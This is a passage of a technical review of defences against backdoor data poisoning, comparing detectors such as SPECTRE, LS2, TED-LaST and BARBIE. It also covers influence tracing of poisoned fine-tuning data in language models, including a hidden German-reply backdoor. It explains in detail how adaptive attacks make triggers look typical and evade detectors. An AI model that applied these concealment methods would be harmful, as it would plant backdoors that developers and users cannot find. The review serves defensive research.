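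BaDLoss also discards many clean images. It removes 20,000 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10. Datasets with only one of these attacks contained fewer than 600 poisoned images on average, so typically about 97% or more of the removed images were clean. Average accuracy on clean images fell from 91.9% to 85.1%.

### Rare examples are atypical too

Alex and colleagues warn that BaDLoss may discard more images from small classes, because a network with few examples of something learns it less steadily. Research on memorisation explains why losing such images matters. The memorisation value of a training example x with label y is

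mem(x) = P(correct on x, trained with x) − P(correct on x, trained without x),

where each term is the probability that a newly trained network gives x the label y. Suppose that a network classifies a photograph of an unusual bird correctly 95% of the time if the photograph was in its training data, and 30% of the time if it wasn't. The memorisation value is 0.65. The network can't work out the label reliably from the other birds, so it has to memorise it.

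Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, note that about 40% of the training images in the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100 have a memorisation value above 0.15. They describe these images as statistically indistinguishable from outliers and mislabelled images. Yet Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found that memorising some of them makes a network significantly more accurate on similar new images. The benefit is greatest for groups with few examples.

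A defender who discards only the examples a network learns quickly will miss poison that it learns slowly. A cut-off on both sides, like the one in BaDLoss, catches more poison, but it also discards rare, useful examples that the network learns slowly.

Memorisation value is a poor test for backdoors. If 500 images have the same patch and the same false label, removing one makes little difference, since the model can learn the same rule from the other 499. Each poisoned image would have a low memorisation value, like an ordinary photograph, while a single mislabelled photograph could have a high one. A defender has to consider the 500 images together to see the effect of the poison.

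### Groups that generalise only to themselves

In *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021) assume that clean and poisoned data are incompatible, meaning that training on one doesn't improve performance on the other. For any set of examples, one can train a network on a random part of the set and measure its error on the whole set. They proved that, if the incompatibility holds, the smallest set with the lowest error is either entirely clean or entirely poisoned, because mixing the two only makes the set harder to learn from a sample.

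Nobody can test every possible set, so inverse self-paced learning approximates the search. It trains a network on a random sample of the data, measures the loss on every example, and keeps the examples with the lowest loss. It then trains on a sample of those, measures every loss again, and keeps fewer. If the kept examples are mostly clean, the network will do badly on the poisoned ones, which will drop out. The method sets the final group aside and repeats the process on the remaining data until it has divided up the whole dataset.

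To work out which groups are clean, the defender trains a separate network on each group and tests it on all the groups. A network votes for a group if it classifies more than half of that group correctly, and its vote is weighted by the number of examples it trained on. The defender keeps the groups whose weighted votes add up to more than half the number of examples in the dataset. This relies on most examples being clean.

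Anti-Backdoor Learning treats low loss as a sign of poison, but inverse self-paced learning treats it as a sign that an example fits with the current group, whether that group is clean or poisoned. Inverse self-paced learning therefore doesn't depend on whether poison is easier or harder to learn. In 134 of 165 tests on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, it reduced the attack success rate to below 1%. Clean accuracy fell by about two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on traffic signs.

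Clean-label attacks can violate the assumption that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve performance on clean ones. A correctly labelled picture of a dog with a patch in the corner still teaches the network something about dogs, so training on it can improve performance on clean pictures.

### Feature strength

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, measured how much a group of examples affects the network. They argue that a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset.

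A feature in this sense is anything that an image either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square. Let g(k) be the network's average output on images with the feature when exactly k training images have it, and the image being tested isn't one of them. The output is a margin, which measures how strongly the network favours the image's given label over the alternatives. The strength of the feature is

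s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the improvement from one more training image with the feature. Another photograph of a rare dog breed may improve the network's output on that breed a lot, while another photograph with grass in it changes very little.

A successful backdoor must have some strength by this definition. The network doesn't follow the trigger with no poisoned images but does with all p of them, so g(0) is low and g(p) is high. The values s(0), s(1), …, s(p − 1) add up to g(p) − g(0), so they can't all be small unless p is very large.

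The defender doesn't know which feature to test, and so needs a way to compare all groups of images. Khaddaj and colleagues approximate the network's output on an image z as a sum:

output on z ≈ the sum of w(z, i) over every image i in the training set.

The weight w(z, i) is the effect on image z of including image i in the training set. To estimate the weights, the researchers trained 100,000 networks in each setting, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They could then use the weights to estimate the strength of any feature, which is roughly the average effect that images with the feature have on one another, minus the average effect that all other images have on them.

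Finding that group exactly would take too long, so the researchers used a search that starts with a random group and repeatedly swaps one image out and another in, choosing the swap that helps most, until no swap helps. They ran this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes and scored each image by how often it was in the final group. They removed the highest-scoring 10% of images in seven of the eight settings and 20% in setting 2, then retrained the network.

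They report the scores' performance as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%.

In the table below, the first AUROC column tests the assumption about feature strength. The researchers calculated it using their knowledge of which images were poisoned. The second AUROC column tests the scores from the search, which a real defender could compute. The last three columns show accuracy on test images with the trigger. This accuracy is low when the backdoor works. All figures are percentages.

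| Setting and share of data poisoned | AUROC, poison known | AUROC, search scores | Accuracy with no defence | After inverse self-paced learning | After removing the strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. False labels, 1.5 | 99.9 | 94.3 | 19.9 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| 2. False labels, 5 | 60.9 | 92.3 | 12.9 | 85.8 | 83.1 |
| 3. False labels, 1.5 | 98.0 | 74.4 | 49.6 | 85.6 | 84.1 |
| 4. False labels, 5 | 97.7 | 80.2 | 10.7 | 85.2 | 83.7 |
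| 5. Clean-label with distorted images, 1.5 | 99.9 | 93.4 | 75.6 | 85.9 | 83.7 |
| 6. Clean-label with distorted images, 5 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 41.9 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| 7. Clean-label with trigger only, 5 | 97.0 | 91.1 | 71.7 | 82.3 | 84.0 |
| 8. Clean-label with trigger only, 10 | 98.3 | 95.5 | 52.1 | 71.3 | 84.7 |

The assumption failed in setting 2. That dataset had 2,500 poisoned images, so a random half contained about 1,250, enough for the network to learn the trigger fully. Adding one more poisoned image made almost no difference, so the feature's strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the AUROC from 60.9% to 99.3%. The researchers also used these smaller subsets for the search scores. Setting 4 had just as much poison but didn't have this problem, so the right subset size depends on the attack. A defender who doesn't know the attack might need to try several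 sizes, training a new collection of networks for each.

The search scores are less accurate than the first column might suggest, especially in settings 3 and 4. Removing the highest-scoring images still disabled the backdoor in all eight settings, with accuracy on triggered images between 83% and 85%. Most of the removed images were clean. For example, at a poisoning rate of 1.5%, at most 750 of the 5,000 removed images were poisoned.

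Inverse self-paced learning did slightly better in the first six settings, with far less computation, and kept slightly more accuracy on clean images. It did worse in the last two, where the attacker added a trigger to correctly labelled images without otherwise distorting them. These are the attacks in which poisoned images are most likely to help the network classify clean ones.

Khaddaj and colleagues also tested SPECTRE, the best detector in the comparison by Qi and colleagues. In setting 1, accuracy on triggered images was 20.2% with SPECTRE, almost the same as with no defence. A detector that does well on one set of attacks can therefore do poorly on another.

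### Tracing influence in language models

Training 100,000 copies of a large language model would be far too expensive. Researchers instead estimate the influence of a training example from a single model, usually with gradients. The classic formula is

influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train),

where the two ∇L terms are the gradients of the loss on the test and training examples, and H describes how the loss curves around the model's current weights. If a small training step on one example would also reduce the loss on the other, the formula gives the pair a strong influence. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) explains the hope behind such methods: unsafe training data should have a disproportionate influence on unsafe outputs.

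In practice, these estimates can miss the poison because the model has learned it so well. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, explain that an example with almost no loss has a very small gradient, so the formula gives it almost no influence. The quick learning that helps Anti-Backdoor Learning find poison therefore hides it from influence estimates. They rescale the gradients so that only direction matters. In tests on text, images and speech, the improved method often found all of the poisoned examples without flagging any clean ones.

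But the defender needs an affected output to trace back to the training data. Hammoudeh and Lowd look for one by checking which inputs have an unusual number of highly influential training examples. This can reveal a backdoor only if at least one of the inputs they check contains the trigger.

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether three gradient-based methods could take an input with a trigger and find training examples with the same trigger. They used two fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters. When the data contained one trigger, the top-ranked example was correct 72% to 82% of the time. With five triggers, this fell to between 16% and 43%. Looking for the training examples with representations most similar to the input's was right at least 95% of the time in every test. The researchers attribute the gradient-based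 methods' poor results to errors in approximating the Hessian (H) and to the models not having reached the minimum of the loss that the theory requires. They add that a large change in a model's weights may not change its behaviour much.

Newer estimators have improved on this, though not enough to clean a dataset. In a test described in *f-INE* (2025), researchers added biased instructions to a small fine-tuning dataset that made the model more negative about Joe Biden, then ranked the training examples by their influence on answers about him. The top 20% of the ranking contained just over 60% of the biased instructions, compared with 44% for an earlier method. Deleting that 20% would leave almost 40% of the biased instructions in the dataset, even though the researchers knew which topic to test.

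Useful data can also resemble the data that a defender wants to remove. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for influence methods, includes safe refusals of toxic requests among the harmless training data. Developers add such refusals to make models safer, but influence methods were much worse at picking out unsafe data when the refusals were present.

Defenders of text classifiers can look for influential words without having seen the backdoor triggered. *SCOUT* (2025) introduces a method that trains a temporary model on a balanced sample of the suspect data and measures how strongly each token pushes predictions towards a given class. A token that does this strongly and consistently is a possible trigger, even if it looks natural in context. The method removes the suspicious examples and trains the final model on the rest, which adds 19% to 32% to the time for one fine-tuning run. It needs a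 fixed list of classes, which an open-ended chatbot doesn't have.

An example's influence also depends on the rest of the training data. Clarke and colleagues kept the dataset for the hidden German backdoor at 30,000 examples and varied how many were poisoned. The model replied in German to 58.7% of prompts containing the trigger when 30% of the examples were poisoned, but to none when all of them were. Khaddaj and colleagues' linear model gives each example a fixed effect, so it can't represent this dependence in general, although it may be accurate for random subsets with about the same mixture of clean and poisoned data.

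## What happens when an attacker makes the trigger look typical?

The separation between poisoned and clean examples is a side effect of how attackers usually construct the poison. An attacker who understands why it arises can avoid most of it. Qi and colleagues showed this for an attacker who supplies only a small part of the training data and doesn't control the training.

### Making the trigger unreliable

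They start from two explanations for the separation. One is that training produces a very strong response to the trigger, and the other is that the network treats the poisoned images as a separate task. If the attacker wants the network to classify any patched picture as a plane, the network can learn "patch means plane" as a shortcut, because that rule doesn't depend on features like wings or fur. Nothing in training then makes the network represent patched frogs the way it represents real planes.

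Both explanations depend on the trigger reliably predicting the label, so Qi and colleagues made it unreliable. They put the trigger on images from all classes, gave some of these images the target label, and left the correct label on the others. A network that always followed the trigger would misclassify the correctly labelled ones. To fit the data, it must use the trigger together with the rest of the image, so its representation of a poisoned image mixes the two.

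Tang and colleagues used correctly labelled images with a trigger to restrict a backdoor to one class, but SCAn and SPECTRE still detected the poisoned images. Qi and colleagues went further by putting only weak, varied versions of the trigger in the training data, which makes the poisoned images less likely to form a tight group. The attacker uses the full trigger only on the finished model, where it is strong enough to outweigh what the network learned from the correctly labelled images.

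The researchers tested two versions on CIFAR-10. Adaptive-Blend overlays a faint image on the whole picture, and Adaptive-Patch uses small patches. Each had 150 mislabelled images, as in the comparison of six ordinary attacks. In each detector's column, the first number is the percentage of these images that the detector removed, and the second is the attack success rate after retraining.

| Attack | Success rate with no defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
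|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5 | 13.3 / 62.0 | 0.0 / 76.0 | 0.0 / 78.2 | 6.9 / 69.0 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5 | 10.0 / 93.1 | 0.0 / 97.5 | 0.0 / 97.5 | 0.0 / 94.8 |

SPECTRE had removed at least 96% of the poison in every ordinary attack. When the trigger was made to look typical, it removed 7% in one case and 0% in the other, and the backdoors still worked 69% and 95% of the time after retraining. SPECTRE also discarded roughly 250 clean images. A defender who looked through the discarded images would see almost only ordinary pictures and might conclude that the dataset was safe.

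The poison was somewhat atypical. Spectral signatures discards about 4.5% of each class, so discarding the same number of images at random would have removed about 4.5% of the poison. Spectral signatures removed two to three times as much, which is still far too little to disable the backdoor.

### What concealment costs

Correctly labelled trigger images hide the poison but also teach the network to ignore the trigger. Qi and colleagues measured this trade-off for Adaptive-Blend by increasing the number of correctly labelled trigger images while keeping the number of mislabelled ones fixed at 150. All figures are percentages.

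| Correctly labelled trigger images | Success rate with no defence | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Success rate after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 67.3 | 9.1 |
| Few | 83.9 | 37.1 | 37.9 |
| More | 76.5 | 6.9 | 69.0 |
| Many | 70.4 | 0.0 | 68.5 |
| Most | 56.5 | 0.0 | 62.8 |

As the attacker makes the trigger look more typical, the backdoor's success rate without a defence falls steadily from 89% to about 57%. Against a defender who uses SPECTRE, it rises from 9% to well over 50%. Concealment therefore lowers the success rate only when there is no defence. Good detectors still help somewhat, because an attacker who prepares for them ends up with a weaker backdoor.

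The weak, varied triggers matter too. When the researchers used the same full trigger in training and in the attack, the attack success rate without a defence was only 52.1%, and SPECTRE still removed 28.0% of the poison. Using less poison was no substitute for either technique, since SPECTRE removed 84.0% of the poisoned images from an ordinary blending attack that used just 50.

The detectors also began to find much more of the poison when there were about 1,000 mislabelled images. With so many examples, the trigger is a statistically important pattern in the data, and the network learns a strong response to it despite the correctly labelled images. This limits attackers' ability to plant more poison than a filter can remove.

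The limit varies by dataset. In *LS2*, Peng, Yang and colleagues repeated the attacks on 130,000 larger photographs in 100 classes. When 1% of the images (about 1,300) were poisoned, SPECTRE removed roughly half of the poison, and the two attacks still succeeded 74.8% and 50.5% of the time. When 5% were poisoned, SPECTRE removed more than 90% of the poison and brought both success rates below 6%.

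How well the attacks hid their poison also varied with the network and the task. On CIFAR-10, Peng and colleagues used a different network from Qi and colleagues and got much the same result. SPECTRE removed 2.6% of the poison in Adaptive-Blend and 4.0% in Adaptive-Patch. On traffic signs, it removed 42.7% and 31.2%. With a third type of network on CIFAR-10, SPECTRE reduced the success rate of Adaptive-Blend from 70.0% to 21.3%. Whether an image looks typical depends on the network that represents it, and an attacker who only supplies data doesn't choose the network.

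Some difference remained even where all four detectors failed. Qi and colleagues used their knowledge of which examples were poisoned to find the flat boundary that best separates poisoned from clean representations. The two groups were much closer together than in ordinary attacks, but they did not fully overlap. Part of this gap may come from fitting the boundary to the same points it was meant to separate. They left open whether an attacker who controls only the data could close the gap. An attacker who controls the training can go further by training the model to make the two groups' representations match.

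### Restoring the separation

If the remaining difference is too small for a detector to find, a defender can try to enlarge it. Peng and colleagues did this with label smoothing, a common technique that makes labels slightly less certain. With ten classes and a smoothing rate of 0.1, the network is trained to give the stated label a probability of 91% and each of the others 1%. Smoothing tends to pull the representations of each class into a tighter cluster. When the researchers randomly split every class in half and gave the halves very different smoothing rates, each class visibly separated into two clusters.

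Poisoned and clean images should split in the same way if they receive different rates. The defender doesn't know which images are which, but can use the speed at which the network learns them. The method, called LS2, trains the network for a few epochs and records each image's margin, which is the network's score for the given label minus its highest score for any other. It averages the margins over those epochs to get mᵢ for image i, and sets the image's smoothing rate to

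αᵢ = β · (mᵢ − m_min) / (m_max − m_min),

where β is the highest rate allowed, and m_min and m_max are the lowest and highest averages in the dataset. Training then continues with the new rates, after which the defender runs a detector such as SPECTRE.

LS2 works whether the network learns the poison quickly or slowly, as long as it learns clean images at a different speed. In both of Qi and colleagues' attacks, the network learned the poison slowly, probably because images with the same trigger had conflicting labels. The conflicting labels that hid the poison from SPECTRE may therefore have helped LS2 find it. With LS2, SPECTRE removed 82.0% of the poison in Adaptive-Blend and 80.0% in Adaptive-Patch. The attacks then succeeded about 2.5% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell by three to five percentage points. In the same tests, Anti-Backdoor Learning, which looks for images that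 the network learns quickly, left success rates of 68.6% and 47.3%.

Better separation didn't help every detector. Activation clustering still found almost none of the poison on CIFAR-10, because k-means handles such small groups badly. Giving every image the same smoothing rate also helped SPECTRE against these two attacks, but made it less effective against one clean-label attack, whose success rate was 0.5% with SPECTRE alone and 73.3% when uniform smoothing was added.

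Peng and colleagues then designed an attack against LS2. They began with a clean-label attack whose poison has learning speeds fairly close to those of clean images, and put only part of the trigger in the training data. As they reduced that part, the share of poison that SPECTRE and LS2 removed fell from 94.0% to 48.7%. But the attack's success rate with no defence also fell, from 78.2% to 29.1%, and after the defence it was never above 13.5%.

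This test is useful because it covers a range of attack strengths, but a harder test is possible. All the images with the trigger carried the target label, so the attack left out images from other classes that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels, which were central to Qi and colleagues' success. The researchers also didn't select poisoned images for having ordinary learning speeds.

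*LFPD* (Guo, Demontis and colleagues, 2024) found another use for those correctly labelled images. The method compares small details around sharp corners in the raw pictures to find pairs with unusually many matches. Images with the same trigger match each other, whatever their labels. Training then pulls the representations of matching images together, which moves the poison away from the rest of the target class. The method found nearly all the poison in both attacks, with false positive rates of 0.2% or less. However, the researchers used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to choose the cut-off. They also reported no test against an attacker who knew of the method and might choose a trigger without distinctive corners.

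A newer defence gives the network separate branches for learning poisoned and clean features. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tests it on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who tries to make the two kinds of features similar. The defence reduced the attack's success rate from 80.84% to 1.90%. According to the paper, this is because the similarity comes from a special training objective and largely disappears when a defender trains without it. The attack also lowered accuracy on clean images, which was 75.58% under the attack and 90.03% with the defence. A loss that large might arouse suspicion even without a backdoor detector.

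### Measuring something else

A defender can also use a different measure without changing the training. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) follows an input through all the layers of a network. At each layer, it ranks the known clean examples by their distance from the input and records the rank of the nearest one from the class that the network finally predicts. A normal picture of a plane tends to stay near other planes. A picture of a frog with a trigger that makes the network predict "plane" starts near other frogs and ends near planes, so its ranks change more between layers.

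The same team's earlier detector, TED, also used these ranks. It worked against correctly labelled trigger images on their own, but worked poorly when Qi and colleagues combined them with partial triggers. The new version compares each input only with the class the network predicts, and gives more weight to layers that clearly separate the classes. It needs some correctly labelled clean examples, 200 per class in these tests.

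The researchers report an F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of flagged inputs that have a trigger. On CIFAR-10, the F1 score for Adaptive-Blend was 69.4% with TED and 93.7% with TED-LaST. For Adaptive-Patch, it was 79.3% with TED and 92.9% with TED-LaST. Half of the test inputs had a trigger, which makes high precision easy to achieve. The Adaptive-Blend figures imply that TED-LaST had a true positive rate of about 93% and a false positive rate of about 6%. At those rates, if only one input in 1,000 had a trigger, fewer than 2% of the flagged inputs would have one.

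Mo and colleagues also built harder attacks, in which the same trigger leads to different target labels depending on the original class and the trigger's strength. The most elaborate one on CIFAR-10 lowered the F1 score to 87.9%. These attacks combine known tricks for confusing detectors in general, but none adjusts the poison to make its ranks look normal, which an attacker with full knowledge of TED-LaST would try to do.

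Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, test whole models instead of single examples. They mix the representations of two classes and measure how much of one it takes to change the network's answer. If v_b is a representation of class b and v_k is one of class k, the relative competition score is the smallest β for which the network assigns

(1 − β)v_b + βv_k

to class k. A high score means that class b is hard to displace. In an early test, the target class's average score was 0.65 with an ordinary patch attack and 0.35 with Adaptive-Patch. For comparison, the averages for two different classes in a clean network were 0.52 and 0.44. Weakening the trigger's dominance had made the score unusually low instead of unusually high, and BARBIE flags a model for either.

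The defender needs no images, because BARBIE searches for representations that the later layers assign confidently to each class. The defender does need some clean models to establish the normal range of scores, and the researchers used 60 per dataset. On four image datasets, BARBIE detected at least 99.6% of the models with Qi and colleagues' backdoors, with a false positive rate of 0.3% to 3.7%. But flagging a model doesn't identify which training examples its developer should remove.

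Zhang and colleagues tested BARBIE against two attacks of their own, in which the attacker controls the training. One makes the representations of triggered images similar to those of the target class, and the other spreads them out so that BARBIE's search is less likely to find them. BARBIE detected 99.98% of the resulting models on average. But both attacks change the distances between representations, while BARBIE measures how strongly they compete. The researchers did not test an attack that trains the model to have normal competition scores.

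Another of their experiments, on encoders, suggests that BARBIE has limits. Encoders are networks that learn representations without labels, and other developers then use them to build classifiers. BARBIE detected at least 97.8% of models with an ordinary encoder backdoor. When the attacker also made the overall distribution of triggered representations match that of clean ones, detection fell to 74.4% on one task and 86.0% on another, with false positive rates of almost 6%.

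### How well informed the test attackers are

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading conferences and found that researchers "almost never" tested the defences against adaptive attackers, who know how a defence works. More than 73% of the defences were evaluated on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. When the team tested a selection of defences on harder datasets and stealthier attacks, many results were substantially worse than the published ones.

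An attack described as adaptive may have been designed against an older defence. Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch target latent separation, which SPECTRE relies on, so they are not adaptive attacks on a detector that measures something else. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) introduces a detector designed to distinguish a class's natural features from those of a trigger, and tests it on Adaptive-Blend and on a new variant designed to blur that distinction. The detector remained effective against both.

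The most direct approach is to attack the detector's score. *DEFUSE* (2026) describes a defence for encoders that reconstructs an image from its representation and checks how well the result matches the original. In one test, the attacker slightly altered the triggered images so that their reconstructions matched better, which lowered the AUROC to 78%, where guessing would give 50%. Adding random noise to the altered images raised the AUROC to 90%, but an attacker who expected the noise could allow for it in the alterations.

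Real attackers often know less than the ones in these experiments. Someone who posts poisoned images on the web can't know which network a developer will train, how much other data it will learn from or which filter the developer will use. In the experiments, all three affected how well the poison stayed hidden. But the code for many detectors is public, so an attacker can train a similar network and test the poison against several detectors before releasing it.

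## Is there a general way to tell a trigger from a natural feature?

Detectors that catch one kind of trigger miss another, so attackers can choose triggers that a given detector misses. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no single test can tell triggers from natural features in general. In their view, a trigger is just another feature of the data, and a defender has to assume something about the data or the attack to pick it out.

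### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

Detectors such as spectral signatures treat poisoned examples as outliers, an approach that comes from robust statistics. Statisticians who use it usually know roughly how clean data behave. If clean measurements follow a bell curve, for example, they can calculate how many should lie far from the average and suspect any excess. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

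To show how ordinary a trigger can look, researchers generated pictures of hats and pasted them onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, leaving the correct labels in place. A network trained on these pictures was more likely to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. The hat worked as a trigger, but a cat in a hat is only an unusual picture of a cat, so it isn't obvious that a detector should flag it.

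An attacker may not even need to alter the training data. Networks trained on the ordinary ImageNet photographs tend to classify a picture as "tennis ball" when a small tennis ball is added to it. Adding antlers similarly pushes networks trained on CIFAR-10 towards "deer". The antlers are the better example because a frog with antlers is not a deer, whereas a picture with an added tennis ball does show a tennis ball, so the network's label is arguably correct.

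Imagine a dataset with 100 photographs of cats in hats. Cat owners may have taken them all, or an attacker may have pasted in the hats so skilfully that the files are exactly the same as they would be in the first case. A detector that uses only the dataset must flag the photographs with the same probability, q, in both cases. Its true positive rate and false positive rate are therefore both q, which is no better than guessing. Examining the trained network doesn't help either, because the same data and training procedure produce the same network.

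### What existing defences assume

Many defences do work against many attacks, so they must rely on assumptions that often hold. Khaddaj and colleagues identify four.

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE all assume latent separation. Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks make this assumption fail.

Other defences rely on the trigger having a certain shape or size. Some are based on the assumption that a trigger alters a picture only slightly, so they search for a small change that makes the model give pictures the target label. A hat used as a trigger is too large to fit that assumption, yet it wouldn't make a person suspicious.

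Inverse self-paced learning assumes that training on poisoned examples doesn't make a network better at classifying clean ones, which clean-label attacks can violate.

The last assumption is that the features a network needs are all common in the clean data, each appearing in more examples than the attacker can poison. A defender can then split the data into many separate parts, train a network on each, and let the networks vote. An attacker who adds 20 poisoned examples can affect at most 20 of the networks, so an answer that leads by more than 40 votes is safe, whatever the trigger looks like. But many useful features are rare, as the research on memorisation found, and a network trained on a small part of the data may never learn them. Khaddaj and colleagues note that if the classifier is to stay competitive, such methods can guarantee protection against only a limited number of poisoned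 examples.

"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. It argues that if a natural feature were stronger, that feature would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the planted one first. This reasoning suits a defender who worries about any kind of manipulation. It is less useful to someone who wants to know whether a supplier tampered with the data, because the strongest feature may be natural.

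### Triggers in models that nobody attacked

Researchers call a weakness like the antlers a natural backdoor. It acts like a planted one, but the model learned it from ordinary data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports a test of where these weaknesses come from. The researchers used 100 images to construct four triggers that worked on three normally trained ImageNet networks, then tried them on networks with other designs. The triggers still worked, although one was slightly less effective on three of the networks. The researchers concluded that the dataset is an important cause, and suspect that the networks learned similar low-level patterns from it.

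In *Statistical Adversaries* (July 2026), Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski searched ImageNet, rather than trained models, for patterns strongly linked to particular labels, using statistical controls to discard links that could be due to chance. The remaining patterns changed networks' predictions in predictable ways, had more targeted effects than general damage such as blurring, and worked across different kinds of network. Predictable changes are not the same as the almost complete control that a planted patch often has, but the study suggests that someone with only the dataset can look for usable triggers without poisoning anything.

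Attackers can also use triggers that already occur in everyday life. Xin, Lyu and Ma (2026) used sounds from nature and daily life as triggers in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*.

Natural backdoors make it harder to judge a detector. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on detecting backdoored models, warns that a weakness in a clean model could set off a detector and cause a false positive. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the defender wants to know. A company that plans to accuse a supplier of sabotage needs to know who put the trigger there, while one that only wants a model outsiders can't manipulate should care about natural backdoors too.

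*Securing Code Understanding* (2026), a study of language models for code, distinguishes two kinds of pattern that can fool a clean model. A natural backdoor comes from a feature of the training data that happens to go with a certain answer, so a developer could in principle trace it to that data. A universal adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker can apply to almost any input to cause errors, and it need not resemble anything meaningful.

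### What the argument rules out

The argument rules out a detector that works on every dataset and against every attack without outside knowledge. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved a formal result of this kind in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They treated detection as a statistical test and showed that no detector can work universally without knowing something about the attacker, unless the data can take only very few values. They add that detection can still succeed in specific scenarios, as it does with many published methods.

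Defenders usually have outside knowledge. They can often spot false labels, and they may know who supplied each part of the data or have a small trusted set to compare it with. If cats wear hats ten times as often in one supplier's photographs as in all the others, that is a reason to investigate, even though each photograph looks normal.

Attackers who want their triggers to pass as natural features also have to accept some limits. A hat has to look plausible on a cat, unlike an arbitrary patch, which can go anywhere. Hats also appear in ordinary images, so a natural-looking trigger may go off by accident and reveal the backdoor. Khaddaj and colleagues' examples show that triggers can look like natural features, but not that most do.

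This leaves open what defenders can achieve with particular kinds of knowledge, and several groups have proved theorems about it. Some are encouraging and others seem to make defence hopeless. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions about who controls the training, who chooses the trigger and what the defender can see.

### When poisoning can plant a backdoor at all

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) studied an attacker who only adds data. The attacker knows what the clean data look like and chooses a trigger from a family of allowed changes, none of which alters the true label of a normal input. The attacker applies the trigger to random examples of one class and labels them as the other. An honest learner then picks a classifier that makes as few errors as possible on the combined data.

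Whether this can work depends on how much the learner could memorise beyond what the task requires, which Manoj and Blum call the memorisation capacity. It is the largest number k of separate groups of inputs such that, for every way of giving each group one of the two labels, some classifier available to the learner produces those labels and is still right on normal data with probability 1. The groups must therefore consist of inputs that practically never occur in normal data.

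For example, suppose a classifier accepts lists of 1,000 numbers and separates two classes with a flat boundary, but real inputs vary in only 10 independent directions. The other 990 directions are unused. An attacker can push an input along one of them without changing anything that matters for the true label, and the learner can tilt the boundary to give the pushed inputs any label. The memorisation capacity is at least 990, so the classifier can learn 990 different triggers at once. If there are enough unused directions, a random direction will probably work, so the attacker doesn't need to know the data.

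The capacity can also be zero. If real inputs fill every part of the space, moving a flat boundary in any direction causes errors on normal inputs. More flexible classifiers can have spare capacity even then. For example, inputs might be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a classifier might be able to switch its answer up to ten times along that line when the task needs only two switches. The classifier can use the other eight to change its answer at four exact values, which a random input would almost never hit.

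Manoj and Blum proved that a backdoor attack of this kind can succeed if some allowed trigger gives a capacity of at least one, and that it can't succeed if the capacity is zero. The idea behind the first half is that some classifier fits both the clean and the poisoned data perfectly. The learner will therefore choose a classifier with no training errors, and with enough poisoned examples, a classifier that fits them will also obey the trigger on new inputs. The number that suffices is of the order of

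(d + log(1/δ)) / ε,

where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail and δ is the chance that the whole attack fails. The number d is the VC dimension, a measure of flexibility: the largest number of inputs that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. A straight line on a page can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways but can't do this for any four, so its VC dimension is 3.

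The number of clean examples doesn't appear in the formula, which fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. But the formula doesn't explain why 250 poisoned documents were enough, because d grows with the number of parameters and would be enormous for a language model.

### Finding poison and resisting it

Manoj and Blum also asked what a learner can do who knows the family of allowed triggers, though not the one the attacker chose. Such a learner can train for robustness by minimising

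the average over examples (x, y) of maxₚ 1[h(p(x)) ≠ y],

where p ranges over the allowed triggers, h is the classifier, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An example counts as an error if any allowed trigger would make the classifier depart from the example's given label.

Poison makes this error hard to minimise. The classifier must label a clean 3 as "3" whatever patch someone adds, but the poisoned examples label a patched 3 as "7". With enough data and enough poison, the classifier cannot fit both, so the average error stays high, a sign that something is wrong. If the error is low, the classifier resists the backdoor. In a small test with handwritten digits, the error rose with the share of poison.

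They then proved that removing enough poison from a dataset is nearly equivalent to learning a classifier that resists every allowed trigger. Removing the poison makes such a classifier possible because the learner can train for robustness on whatever remains. The reverse is also plausible, because a resistant classifier still recognises a patched 3 and can therefore expose examples with false labels. The theorem for one direction allows up to a third of the data to be poisoned, and the theorem for the other allows up to a sixth. Both concern how much data the learner needs, and the near-equivalence extends to computing time only where training for robustness is itself fast.

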